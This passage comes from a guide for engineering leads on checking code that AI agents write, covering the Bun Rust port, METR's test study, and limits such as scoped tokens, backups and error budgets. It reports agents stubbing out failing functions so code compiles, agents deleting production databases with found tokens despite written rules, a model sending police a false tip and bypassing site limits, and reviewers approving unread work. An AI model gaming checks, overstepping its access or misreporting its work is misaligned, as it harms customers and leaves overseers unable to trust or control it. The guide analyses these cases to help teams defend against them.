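A replica is only useful if it behaves like the original. Jay Taylor, who created the replicas, used popular public client libraries as the standard. These libraries are ready-made code that other programs use to talk to a service, and Taylor's goal was for each one to work with the replica exactly as it does with the real service. This is a good check because the libraries existed before the replicas and the agents didn't help write them. But it misses differences in behaviour that the libraries never use. A service can also change after the team has copied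 it, so a team with replicas still needs some tests on the real services.

The method may also be expensive. McCarthy suggests that a factory has room for improvement if it spends less than $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens. Willison puts that at about $20,000 a month per engineer and says the patterns would interest him far less at that price. He was also surprised to see security software built from code that nobody had reviewed.

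Delinea, which also sells software for controlling access, has since bought StrongDM. It announced the agreement on 15 January, three weeks before McCarthy's post (Delinea, 2026), and completed the purchase on 5 March (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). There seems to be no public account of how the factory has performed under Delinea, or of how many defects have reached customers. Yubico, which makes hardware security keys, advertises a product with Delinea that covers other companies' AI software factories "from code generation through human-gated deployment". It is unclear whether StrongDM's own factory requires a person to approve deployment. It could do so without breaking McCarthy's rules, which forbid people to review the code but don't forbid them to approve a release.

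So StrongDM has published a detailed method and very little about its results. There is much more evidence about a program called Bun.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Users download it more than 22 million times a month, and Claude Code runs on it. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so its creator, Jarred Sumner, now works there.

Sumner was tired of memory bugs in Bun, which had 535,496 lines of code in a language called Zig. A program that borrows memory has to give it back exactly once. If it never does, memory slowly fills up. If it does so too early or twice, the program may crash or corrupt data. Zig largely leaves this to the programmer. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes, except in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the compiler can't verify.

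Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that a translation by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. He tried it with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, running up to 64 agents at once:

1. He spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Agents also worked out how long the program needed each piece of stored data.
2. The agents translated three files as a trial, and then went on to all 1,448.
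3. They fixed about 16,000 errors that the Rust compiler reported.
4. They ran Bun's existing tests and corrected the code until every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others reviewed it and a fourth applied their corrections before the commit. The reviewers saw the change without the writer's reasoning and were told to assume the change was wrong. One reviewer noticed that the new code, which had compiled and looked plausible, handed some memory to another library and then released it before the library had finished with it.

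The tests mattered most. They were written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so they didn't depend on whether Bun itself was in Zig or Rust. On one version of Linux, they made nearly 1.4 million checks. On 5 May, Sumner said publicly that there was a very high chance of throwing all the new code away, according to *Opinion on Bun's RIIR* (2026). A few days into the work, a large share of the tests were passing and the new code closely resembled the old, so he decided to keep it, and he merged it on 14 May.

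Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output. Early on, some of them ran commands that undid each other's work. When he asked for code that compiled, they replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He had the reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. As at OpenAI, he corrected the process and left the agents to correct the code. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were running and that none had been skipped.

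He also read a lot of the code, comparing the Zig and Rust versions side by side. He can't have read most of it carefully, because the pull request added 1,009,272 lines. Someone reading 400 lines an hour, day and night, for 11 days would get through about a tenth of them.

### What the tests missed

On 15 May, the day after the merge, someone reported that the new code failed a check by Miri, a tool that looks for undefined behaviour in Rust programs. A program with undefined behaviour has broken the language's rules, so Rust no longer guarantees what it will do, and it may work correctly for months and then crash. Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026), published on 21 May, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks. It listed most of them as removable, but gave priority to fixing some functions that were wrongly labelled safe.

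More than a million checks had missed this because they compared what Bun produced with what it should have produced. A program can read memory it has already given back and still print the right answer if nothing has overwritten that memory yet. Miri checks how the program uses memory while it runs, but Rust's documentation warns that it covers only those particular runs and can't establish that code is sound in general. Sumner had chosen Rust mainly to prevent memory bugs, but his main check gave weak evidence about whether the code had any. Bun's engineers have since added Miri to their automatic checks for a growing part of the code.

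By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, all since fixed. In one, an agent had left a temporary number in the code that stores long filenames. This lowered the maximum from 8.4 million names to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the lower limit. A tester could have found the fault with a large enough project, but apparently no test used one.

An analysis by a GitHub user, michaellady (2026), in *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust*, criticises the team for relying on the tests alone to decide whether behaviour had changed. The team didn't record what the Zig version did on other inputs and compare the Rust version with it. The analysis also objects that the team altered some tests in the last two days. (AI agents helped to compile it, and its author has had to correct at least one mistake.)

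At least one of those changes was justified. A test gave Bun text nested 25,000 levels deep and checked that it reported an error, because the old version couldn't process anything so deep. The new version used less memory for each level, so it read the text and failed the test. But changing that test looks much like what an agent might do to hide a fault, so a person should review changes to tests even when nobody reads the rest of the code.

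Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, raises a more basic objection in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). He asks why the Zig version had so many bugs if the tests are good enough to catch everything. The same tests had missed those bugs, so he is right that passing them doesn't make Bun free of bugs. Passing them is evidence only that the Rust version does what the Zig version did in the cases they cover. For all other cases, Sumner relied on the close translation, the reviewing agents and his own reading.

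### From merging to everyday use

On 14 May, Sumner thought the evidence was good enough to merge the code but not to release it. Claude Code began using the Rust version on 17 June. Sumner reports that its typical startup time on Linux fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds and that otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026), in *9 posts tagged “bun”*, checked whether Claude Code was using the Rust version by searching the program on his own computer. He found an unreleased Bun version number and the names of 563 Rust files, and concluded that the rewrite was running on millions of devices.

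The first stable release of the Rust version came on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge (Bun, 2026). Shortly before the release, Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* listed announced dates that had passed without a release, beginning with 7 July, and counted more than 5,000 open pull requests. The team was adding many features at the same time, so the rewrite doesn't account for the whole delay. Even so, anyone planning a similar project should allow for the months after the merge as well as the 11 days before it.

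By then there were also direct comparisons between the versions. Sumner had each version prepare the same small project for release 2,000 times. By the end, the old version was using 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one 609. Prisma, which runs customers' programs on Bun, reports a test that ran the same script on both versions to check whether a known memory leak remained. In October, Allam (2026) announced in *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* that Trigger.dev, which runs background jobs for other companies, now offered a system that ran entirely on Bun 1.4.4. These results come from people with different interests and cover uses that Bun's own tests might not.

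### Why a port is easier to check than a new product

A port moves a program to another language or system without changing what it is meant to do, so developers can check the new version against the old one, as in the replacement projects discussed at the Engelberg retreat. Testers call a source of correct answers, such as the old version, an oracle. Sumner's agents didn't have to decide what Bun should do, and his reviewing agents could compare each Rust file with the Zig file it came from.

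StrongDM's team had no old version to consult, so it had to write its scenarios from scratch, and a scenario can be wrong or missing. If the online shop adds a gift registry, the lead has no old registries to replay, and somebody has to decide what should happen when two guests buy the same kettle.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* says that repeating Sumner's success takes a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well, an extremely strong set of tests, and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens without knowing how well the attempt will go. At public prices, the tokens for the Bun rewrite would have cost about $165,000. Most companies would probably find the tests the hardest condition. If an old payroll system has few tests, its behaviour can still serve as the standard for checking a rewrite, but engineers would first have to write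 tests based on that behaviour.

Willison quotes Paul Dix, who thinks people too easily dismiss the Bun rewrite because it had an oracle to check its output against. Dix thinks the rewrite shows that AI can produce very complex software whenever people can build a way to verify it. That seems right, but building the verification may be most of the work. Sumner's team wrote Bun's tests over several years, before anyone planned a port.

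The method has worked again where someone else had already written the tests. In October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) introduced a port of an existing TypeScript type checker, a tool that finds certain mistakes in programs without running them. The port passes all of TypeScript's conformance tests, which define how any such tool should behave, and is at least three times as fast as the original.

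### Code that passes but isn't ready to merge

Tests written for one particular fix check much less than Bun's do. In March, METR (2026) published a study of how much such tests miss. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, in which an agent's fix counts as successful if it passes automatic tests. METR asked four active maintainers of three of the projects to review 296 of the agents' pull requests as they would in real life. Nearly all of these had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

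The maintainers also reviewed 47 fixes that people had written and the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so their judgments were a strict and somewhat inconsistent standard. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' score was on average about 24 percentage points below the automatic tests' score. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests. Some of these only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not solve the original problem, so a lead who relied on these tests would have released some fixes that didn't work.

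Failing the tests was much stronger evidence that a fix was wrong than passing them was that it was right. The maintainers also looked at 31 failed fixes for 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected a valid solution for only one problem. A lead can reasonably send failed work straight back to the agent and save human attention for work that passes.

The models, which range from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, date from mid-2024 to autumn 2025, and newer ones may do much better. METR also gave the agents one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Code quality was the main improvement between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so that part of the gap may already have narrowed. The result is still a good reason not to assume that code is ready to merge because it passes the tests.

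### Checks that report good news by mistake

In METR's study the tests at least ran and reported what they found. That was not always true on the healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied. They describe four failures:

- Several backup monitors watched intermediate steps, not the backups themselves.
- An audit stopped running and raised no alarm.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so missing checks vanished from the total.
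- A monitor mistook long but legitimate work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

A pass rate can mislead when it leaves out checks that never ran. Suppose a team has 100 checks, of which 88 pass, two fail and ten never run. A report that ignores the ten shows a pass rate of 98% (88 out of 90), but the team only has evidence that 88% of its checks pass. The ten that didn't run may be the ones with the most serious problems, because a badly broken system often can't run its checks at all.

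Ferris and Bonilla draw four concerns from these failures, which a lead can ask as questions about any check.

| Question | Example in the online shop |
|---|---|
| Does the check observe the outcome itself, or something that usually accompanies it? | Restore last night's backup on a spare machine and look up an order, rather than confirm that the backup program finished |
| Is there evidence that the check ran? | Show the time of the last completed audit, and raise an alarm if it is more than a day old |
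| Do missing and empty results stay visible? | Divide by the number of checks that should have run |
| Could a wrong result do harm at once? | Let the monitor alert a person, but not restart the payment system by itself |

Bun's release notes are a good example for the third question because they show gaps as well as successes. They report how many tests from Node.js, the older program that Bun aims to replace, Bun passes in each area. It passes 403 out of 415 for web connections, but only 22 out of 110 for the tools that inspect a running program. Sumner dealt with the second question by confirming that the tests were running before he merged the rewrite. On the first question, StrongDM's satisfaction score is open to doubt because an AI model judges whether a user would be satisfied, and real users may differ. A lead could show fifty of the runs to real customers and see how often they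 agree with the model.

The healthcare operator also tested the checks. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told Ferris and Bonilla. She had agents deliberately recreate a fault and confirmed that the matching check failed. In the shop, a lead could have an agent remove the rule about dispatched parcels from a private copy of the code and run the tests. If they still pass, they give no evidence that the rule works. This takes minutes, and the lead can understand the result without knowing how to program. Repeating it with other faults gives a rough value for m in the formula above. If the tests miss three of 20 deliberate faults, m is about 0.15 for faults of that kind.

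Such trials can't reveal which checks are missing. Ferris and Bonilla compared the platform's checks with three well-known lists of security weaknesses and the security rules in American health-privacy law. The operator and her agents had not used any of these when they built the checks, but the checks covered 69 of the 84 items, or 82%. That is an impressive result for someone with no training in software engineering, although the agents' models may have learned about the lists in training. The other 15 items had no check, and the comparison did not establish that each check for the 69 covered items would catch a real attack.

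## How can a lead limit the harm from mistakes nobody caught?

Reading, sampling and outcome checks all let some defects through. What those defects cost depends on how often they happen and how much harm each one does:

expected loss = likelihood × impact

A lead can lower the cost of an escaped defect, k₂, which the earlier calculation of when a change is worth reading treated as fixed. Suppose a fault in the shop's payment code can reach only 5% of customers before someone turns the code off, cutting the cost of the fault from $50,000 to $2,500. A review that used to save $600 on average now saves $30, less than the $60 it costs. Limiting harm can therefore free reading time, but only if the fault becomes apparent while few customers are exposed to it.

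### Working on impact when the likelihood is unknown

Patrick Debois, an engineer who helped start the DevOps movement, argues in *Trust, Accountability and AI Coding Swarms* that the likelihood of an agent's error is "basically unknowable", so a lead should focus on its impact. He judges impact by how far the damage would spread, whether anyone could reverse it, who would notice, and how it would affect the company's reputation, its legal position and people's safety. He would give agents full autonomy on low-impact work and use light checks and close monitoring for medium-impact work. For high-impact work, he would involve a person, use smaller batches and release changes gradually.

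Suppose each change has between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the shop's customer records, at a cost of $1 million. A team that merges 280 changes a month then has an expected loss of $28,000 to $280,000 a month. If a tested backup cuts the cost to $5,000, the expected loss falls to between $140 and $1,400 a month. The likelihood is still uncertain, but the lead no longer needs to know it because the expected loss is small across the whole range.

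Debois overstates his case about ordinary faults, because sampling gives a lead a rough upper limit on their rate, and tests and linters can lower that rate. His case is stronger for rare disasters, which sampling almost always misses, and for new models, which have no record yet.

A lead can also misjudge impact, by believing that an agent can't reach something it can reach. But the lead can test that belief in an afternoon by creating a worthless database and trying to delete it with the agent's own login. The lead can't test that quickly whether the chance of a mistake is one in 10,000.

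### Two deleted databases

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

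The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, it encountered mismatched login details and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete production data. Railway's API carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation.

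The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, the rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, differs from Crane's on two points. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens for a single project, but says the token in this incident covered the whole account and admits that Railway's process made that kind the easiest to create. Crane also complains that Railway stored the backups in the volume they were meant to protect. Abdelwahab replies that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway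 recovered all the data, but 30 hours after the deletion it still couldn't tell Crane whether it would.

Both writers had interests to protect, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway had customers to reassure, but they agree that the agent could use a long-lived token far more powerful than its purpose required. A narrower token was the most important missing barrier, because the deletion would have failed if the token had been limited to web addresses or to staging. The next most important was a delay before deletion became permanent. Railway's website already held deleted volumes for 48 hours in case someone changed their mind, but its API erased them at once. Railway (2026) announced a week later that the API now waits 48 hours too.

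Written rules also prohibited the agent from running destructive commands. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Whether or not that was the real cause, the rules didn't prevent the deletion. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

In an earlier, simpler case in July 2025, Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an app with an agent on Replit, a service for writing and hosting software. On the ninth day, the agent deleted his production database despite many instructions in capital letters. Siddiqi (2026), writing as an outsider in *The system around the code*, traces the deletion to a single credential that gave access to both the development and production systems. He quotes a post from the account of Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, that called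 the deletion "unacceptable and should never be possible". The remedy was to keep the two systems separate.

Replit's agent already had access to production through its normal work. The agent at PocketOS was working in staging and found its own way into production. Separate databases therefore give little protection if someone leaves a production key where an agent in staging can find it.

### One bad change and six limits

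Suppose the agent that built the shop's delivery-address form also adds a job to delete address corrections that customers started but never finished. Nobody reads the code, and the tests pass. But one condition is wrong, so the job deletes the address of every order still waiting in the warehouse, about 1,000 in all.

The lead can first limit the harm by narrowing the job's permissions. The job runs under an account that can change only addresses, so a mistake in its code can't alter payments. The lead can also give each task its own token that expires soon after the task ends. Railway's newer connection for AI tools works roughly this way. Users choose which projects the tool can reach, and its short-lived tokens aren't stored in a file on a laptop. Permissions can't protect the addresses, though, because the job has to delete some of them.

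The agent tries the job in staging, on made-up orders and without access to the production system. If the job wiped every address there, the team would lose a few minutes recreating them. But all the made-up orders are marked as shipped, so the test doesn't trigger the fault, which goes undetected.

The next measure is a staged release, also called a canary release. If the shop first turns the job on for 5% of customers, 50 addresses disappear instead of 1,000. This works less well for rarer faults. If the fault affected only one order in 100, there would be about a 60% chance that none of the 50 orders showed it. The shop would then turn the job on for everyone, and about ten orders would lose their addresses. A staged release also can't contain damage to something that all customers share. For example, it could not have limited the deletion of PocketOS's database to 5% of customers.

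Within ten minutes, a monitor detects too many orders without an address and switches the job off. This is automatic rollback, the return to the previous version without waiting for a person. Automatic repairs can go wrong, as they did when the monitor on the healthcare platform disrupted legitimate work, but here a false alarm would only delay a clean-up. Rollback restores the old software but not the data, so the 50 addresses are still missing.

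Staff recover 46 of the orders from that morning's backup. The other four came in after it was made, so somebody has to phone those customers. The backup survived because the shop keeps it under a separate login that neither the agent nor its code can use. In Crane's words, "Real backups live in a different blast radius." The team has also practised restoring it, which matters because customers are left stranded for 30 hours if the backup takes that long to find.

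The last limit applies to irreversible actions. If the job had only marked addresses as deleted and erased them two days later, staff could have restored all 50 without phoning anyone. A delay also helps before an email or a bank transfer, since nobody can reliably recall either. For some actions, a lead may prefer to require that a person perform them. According to its manual, Railway's command-line tool blocks AI agents from running a command that deletes stored files. Where possible, the limit should cover every route by which an agent can take the action. At PocketOS, the 48-hour delay protected people who used the website, but the agent used the API.

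If each lost address costs $20 to fix, the fault would have cost $20,000 without any of these limits. With them, it cost $80, and the work on the backup took perhaps an hour. The agent was just as likely to make the mistake with the limits as without them.

The lead can then spend scarce reading time on changes whose harm these limits can't contain, such as those that alter shared data or send money or messages out of the company. These include changes to some leaf nodes, such as a gift-wrap page that can email every customer.

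### Reading code and approving actions

Many developers limit harm another way, by having the agent ask before it does anything risky. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 63% said they required approval or warnings before risky actions. This was the most common safeguard against such actions. The survey also asked how often developers approved seven types of action without looking closely. These included running destructive commands, changing production settings and reading files that contain secrets.

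| Developers | Often approved at least one type of action without close review |
|---|---|
| Carefully reviewed most or all generated code | 64 of 105 (61%) |
| Reviewed less of it carefully | 65 of 97 (67%) |
| Knew of a security or privacy incident or bad practice involving agents | 103 of 147 (70%) |
| Knew of none | 20 of 46 (43%) |

The difference between the first two groups could be due to chance, so people who read code carefully were not clearly more careful about actions. The difference between the last two is larger, and its direction is surprising. It remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving more without close review than others did, for six of the seven types.

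Reading code and approving actions guard against different mistakes. A reviewer reads code after the agent has written it, and can reread it or ask a colleague. Someone who approves an action has to predict what it will do, usually in the middle of other work. The action may also leave no trace in the code. At PocketOS, the deletion was a command sent to Railway, so a reviewer could have read every line of the agent's next pull request and found no sign of it. A developer who carefully approves every command could still release an incorrect refund calculation.

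These are self-reported habits, and the sample was not meant to represent all developers. Wu and colleagues kept 203 of 583 responses after removing duplicates, suspected bots and people who answered too fast. Approving without a close look can also be sensible when the action is familiar and harmless, such as listing the files in a folder. But requests that do need a close look arrive among the routine ones, and Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people paid less attention to warnings as they saw more of them.

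So a lead shouldn't rely on approval as the main barrier. If permissions block what an agent never needs and allow what can't do harm, the few remaining requests are more likely to get careful review. Showing what each action would change would also help. Developers who inspected the lines added and removed in a change were less likely to wave through four of the riskier types of action, perhaps because they were used to having something concrete to check.

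The lead should also set these permissions for the whole team. How much freedom an agent had depended much more on the developer using it than on the kind of work, although Debois recommends matching freedom to impact. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in freedom, while differences between activities, such as testing and security work, explained only 2%. In 104 of 175 answers about what would make them more comfortable giving agents autonomy, developers asked for limits on what agents can do, a clearer view of what they are doing, or a way to undo it. One wanted to "decide exactly what the agent can access, modify, delete, or deploy" without supervising every action.

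### Mistakes that stay hidden for months

Rollback, backups and delays are useful only if someone notices the mistake in time. On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a public website. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, reports that the company didn't find out for more than two months, although the tip doesn't seem to have diverted any police work. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026).

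Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes several kinds of unintended action on real systems, including the submission of a sensitive form. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had done minimal harm and were much less serious than the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

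Cutting off access is the strictest permission setting, and it doesn't require estimating how often a model will misbehave. But in tests that no longer connect to the live web, Anthropic can't observe how its models behave there. An engineering lead faces the same tradeoff on a smaller scale. An agent without internet access can't submit anything to a stranger's website, but it also can't look up this week's documentation unless someone supplies a copy.

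The total harm from a repeating mistake is the harm per day multiplied by the number of days before someone stops it. If an agent overpays 30 refunds a day by $4 each, the mistake costs $120 if someone notices after one day and $9,720 if they notice after 81. A 48-hour undo period would have ended 79 days too soon. That period suits a deleted database, which customers notice within minutes, but a wrong tax rate might stay hidden until the accountant prepares the yearly return. A lead should therefore decide how long to keep backups and old records based on how long each kind of mistake could stay hidden.

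A record of the agent's actions helps the lead find a mistake sooner, and then find everything else the agent did the same way. Only 41 of the 203 developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions. The lead doesn't need to read the whole log. A program can pick out actions that should be rare, such as a deletion or a message to an outside website, and a person can review those every morning.

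### Deciding when to slow down

Even with good limits, some mistakes will reach customers every month, and the lead has to decide how many are too many. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, do this with an error budget, an amount of failure that everyone agrees to accept in advance. The team sets a target, for example that 99.9% of orders go through without a fault in any four weeks, and the remainder is the budget:

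error budget = (1 − target) × number of orders

A shop that takes 10,000 orders in four weeks has a budget of ten spoiled orders. While some of that budget is left, the team may release changes freely. Under an example policy published by Google, a team that has used up its budget stops all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target. The policy also requires a written investigation of any single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget. The faulty address job used 40% of the shop's budget, if the four customers whom staff had to phone are counted. The team could keep releasing, but it would have to find out why the fault got through, and would probably discover that staging had no orders waiting in the warehouse.

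An error budget lets the people who want new features and the people who get woken at night argue once, about the reliability target, instead of about every release, as they otherwise tend to. The budget is especially useful with agents, because they can produce changes faster than anyone can assess the risk of each. If a new model makes more mistakes, the budget runs out sooner and releases stop, even if nobody has worked out what is wrong with the model.

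An error budget complements Dodge's inspection plan because it responds to what happens to customers, including failures from defects that every reviewer missed. But it takes effect only after customers have been affected, and it counts only the failures that somebody measures.

The target should differ between parts of the product. The shop might accept a fault in one of every 100 visits to the gift-wrap page but only one in 10,000 payments. When a budget allows only a few faults, the monthly count varies by chance, so a lead shouldn't read much into a rise from three spoiled orders one month to six the next. Some failures don't belong in a budget at all, because a shop wouldn't plan to leak even a few customers' addresses each month, and a deleted database would use up years of budget in nine seconds. A lead can treat unused budget as a reason to release faster, but not as a reason to give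 an agent a more powerful token.

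## When can another agent do the reviewing, and who still signs?

Even after a lead has limited the damage mistakes can do, some changes still need careful review before release, and a team with many agents may produce more of these than its people can read. A reviewing agent, which examines another agent's work, can check every change at any hour. But it will miss some defects, possibly the same ones the first agent missed, and a customer harmed by one will want an answer from a person.

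### Withdrawing human review a few files at a time

Anthropic's Claude Code team handed over much of its review to an agent over more than six months, Cat Wu told Willison. At first, people reviewed every change. The team stopped requiring human review for certain files once it found that the agent was catching every known issue in changes to them.

After an incident, the engineers go back to the pull requests that caused it and work out how the reviewing agent could have caught the fault. They add those pull requests to a test set to check whether later versions of the agent get worse at catching such faults. A new model has to do better than the old one on the team's tests before replacing it.

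The agent now examines every pull request and often does most of the review. Code owners still read all changes to the core of the product. For a complicated change, an engineer may also prepare an explanation to help colleagues review it.

A lead could try the same method on the online shop's gift-wrap page. For three months, a colleague and a reviewing agent would both examine every change to the page without seeing each other's comments. If the colleague finds 30 defects and the agent finds all of them, then by the rule of three the agent probably misses no more than about 10% of defects like those. This estimate applies only to defects that a colleague can find. If the colleague finds only half of all defects, as in the experiments on human review, the changes contained about 30 more, and nobody knows how many of them the agent missed.

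Once the page is exempt, the colleague whose findings justified the exemption no longer reviews it, so the lead will hear about the agent's misses mainly through incidents. Wu did not say whether people still sample changes to the exempted files. A lead who copies the method should keep sampling those changes, under a rule like Dodge's.

The test set has a similar weakness. It contains only faults that somebody noticed, and the engineers adjust the agent until it catches them, so a perfect score is only weak evidence that it will catch new kinds of faults. A lead could set aside a fifth of past incidents and use them only for a final test, like StrongDM's holdout scenarios.

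Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, divides the work by expertise. According to Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*, which reports a talk she gave in 2026, Claude handles style, catches and fixes bugs, and adds tests. People still review these matters:

- Lawyers judge how much legal risk to accept.
- Specialists review security-sensitive code and trust boundaries, the points where a system deals with something it can't fully trust.
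- Product managers and designers contribute product sense and taste.

Fung's list and Wu's rule can conflict on the same change. The shop's delivery-address form is a leaf node, so Wu's rule might exempt it, but under Fung's list part of it would go to a security specialist. A lead would be wise to exempt a file only if both the list and the rule allow it. Fung expects the list to change as models improve.

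Both accounts come from the company that makes the reviewing agent. They show how a team can withdraw human review in stages, but not how this affected quality, because neither gives the number of defects that reached users before and after people stopped reading the exempted files.

### Two reviewers who miss the same things

A second agent starts with a fresh context. The context of the agent that wrote the code still contains its earlier reasoning, including any wrong assumption, which is likely to affect how it reads its own work. A reviewer that sees only the request and the finished change has a better chance of noticing that they don't match.

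A reviewing agent that starts with a fresh context also lacks useful knowledge. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, described code written by an AI assistant that looked valid but depended on faulty assumptions about the company's own systems. It might have passed a quick review, and it would have taken down the database. A reviewing agent that receives only the changed lines can easily make the same assumptions, so it also needs a description of the surrounding system and, ideally, a private copy of that system to test the change on.

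A team can also give each reviewing agent a narrower job. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who runs separate reviews for security and data loss, gaps in the tests, and needless complexity. In the developer's experience, reviewers that try to cover everything tend to give generic advice. This fits the experiment in which people found more security flaws once they knew to look for one. The risk is that a defect falls outside every reviewer's job. For example, all three reviewers might miss that the shop was charging the wrong postage.

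How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether it misses the same defects as the first. Let m be the share of defects that the first reviewer misses, and c the share of those misses that the second reviewer also misses. Then

share of defects that escape both = m × c

Suppose each reviewer, working alone, misses 20% of defects.

| How the second reviewer does on the first one's misses | c | Defects that escape both |
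|---|---|---|
| As well as on any other defect (independent errors) | 20% | 4% |
| Misses half of them | 50% | 10% |
| Misses all of them (identical errors) | 100% | 20% |

In the last row, the second reviewer adds nothing, although it catches 80% of defects and its comments still look useful. A weaker reviewer that tends to miss different defects may be worth more. Suppose the first agent misses 20% of defects and a second agent misses 60% of those, so 12% escape both. If a colleague who misses half of all defects, independently of the first agent, reviewed the work instead, 10% would escape. The colleague's time costs more, so a lead might save it for changes where two percentage points matter.

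The value of c is likely to be high when both agents use the same model. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that a human tester is useful partly because their assumptions and oversights differ from the programmer's. That difference shrinks when one model both writes and judges the code. Giving the agents different instructions may restore some of it, but if the model lacks knowledge of an obscure tax rule, assigning the agents different roles won't supply it.

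Some developers therefore mix models from different companies. In a discussion that Park and colleagues analysed, one developer said that each model has "its own biases and blindspots" and that a second opinion from a different architecture is extremely useful. That is plausible, but the developer gave no measurements, and models from rival companies may still have been trained on much of the same public code.

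A lead can measure c, the share of the first reviewer's missed defects that the second also misses, without much work. The lead collects defects that the first reviewer missed, either from past incidents or planted as a test, and gives the changes containing them to the second. If the second finds 12 out of 20, c is about 40%, so if the first reviewer misses 20% of all defects, 8% would escape both. With only 20 cases, the true c could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. The lead can use this test to rule out a useless second reviewer, but not to choose between two good ones that perform similarly.

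A check that works in an entirely different way is less likely to share an AI model's mistakes. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) describes how Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, pairs AI with automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to establish what a program can and can't do. The technique finds rare bugs in open-source software that the most advanced models miss. Ordinary tests also help if they would catch a fault. A team can check this with mutation testing, which automates the healthcare operator's method of recreating faults. A program makes many small changes to the code and counts how many cause a test to fail. This is slow, so Randall, in *Someone still has to sign it*, suggests running it mainly on agents' riskier changes.

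### Approval without inspection

A reviewing agent can also approve work it hasn't examined. It might open three of the 40 files in a change, run into an error with its search tool, and still confidently report no problems. On the pull request, this looks just like a thorough review of a sound change. The healthcare platform had the same problem when an audit stopped running without raising an alarm.

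The lead should therefore check the harness's log of the review. A short program can compare the files in the change with those the reviewer opened, and withhold approval if the reviewer skipped any. It can also check that the tests ran on the final version of the code. These checks don't show that the reviewer understood the code, since an agent, like a person, can open a file and overlook a fault in it. The lead can test whether the reviewer catches faults by occasionally planting one.

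Some developers attach such programs to the agent's work as hooks, which run automatically at a set point. One developer in the discussions that Park and colleagues studied used a hook to run the most relevant test right after each edit, so that the agent learned of a fault before building three more edits on it.

Repeated review can also create false confidence. In one common arrangement, a reviewing agent sends objections back to the agent that wrote the code until the reviewer has no more. Suppose the reviewer has a 20% chance of missing a defect in each round, and the writer's fixes fail half the time. The defect escapes in the first round in 20% of cases. In another 40%, the reviewer catches it but the fix fails, and the reviewer gets another chance to miss it. Over all rounds, the defect escapes in a third of cases. The lead can prevent this by having the reviewer turn each objection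 into a failing test. The loop then can't end until the test passes, even if the reviewer no longer notices the problem.

### What developers hand over and what they keep

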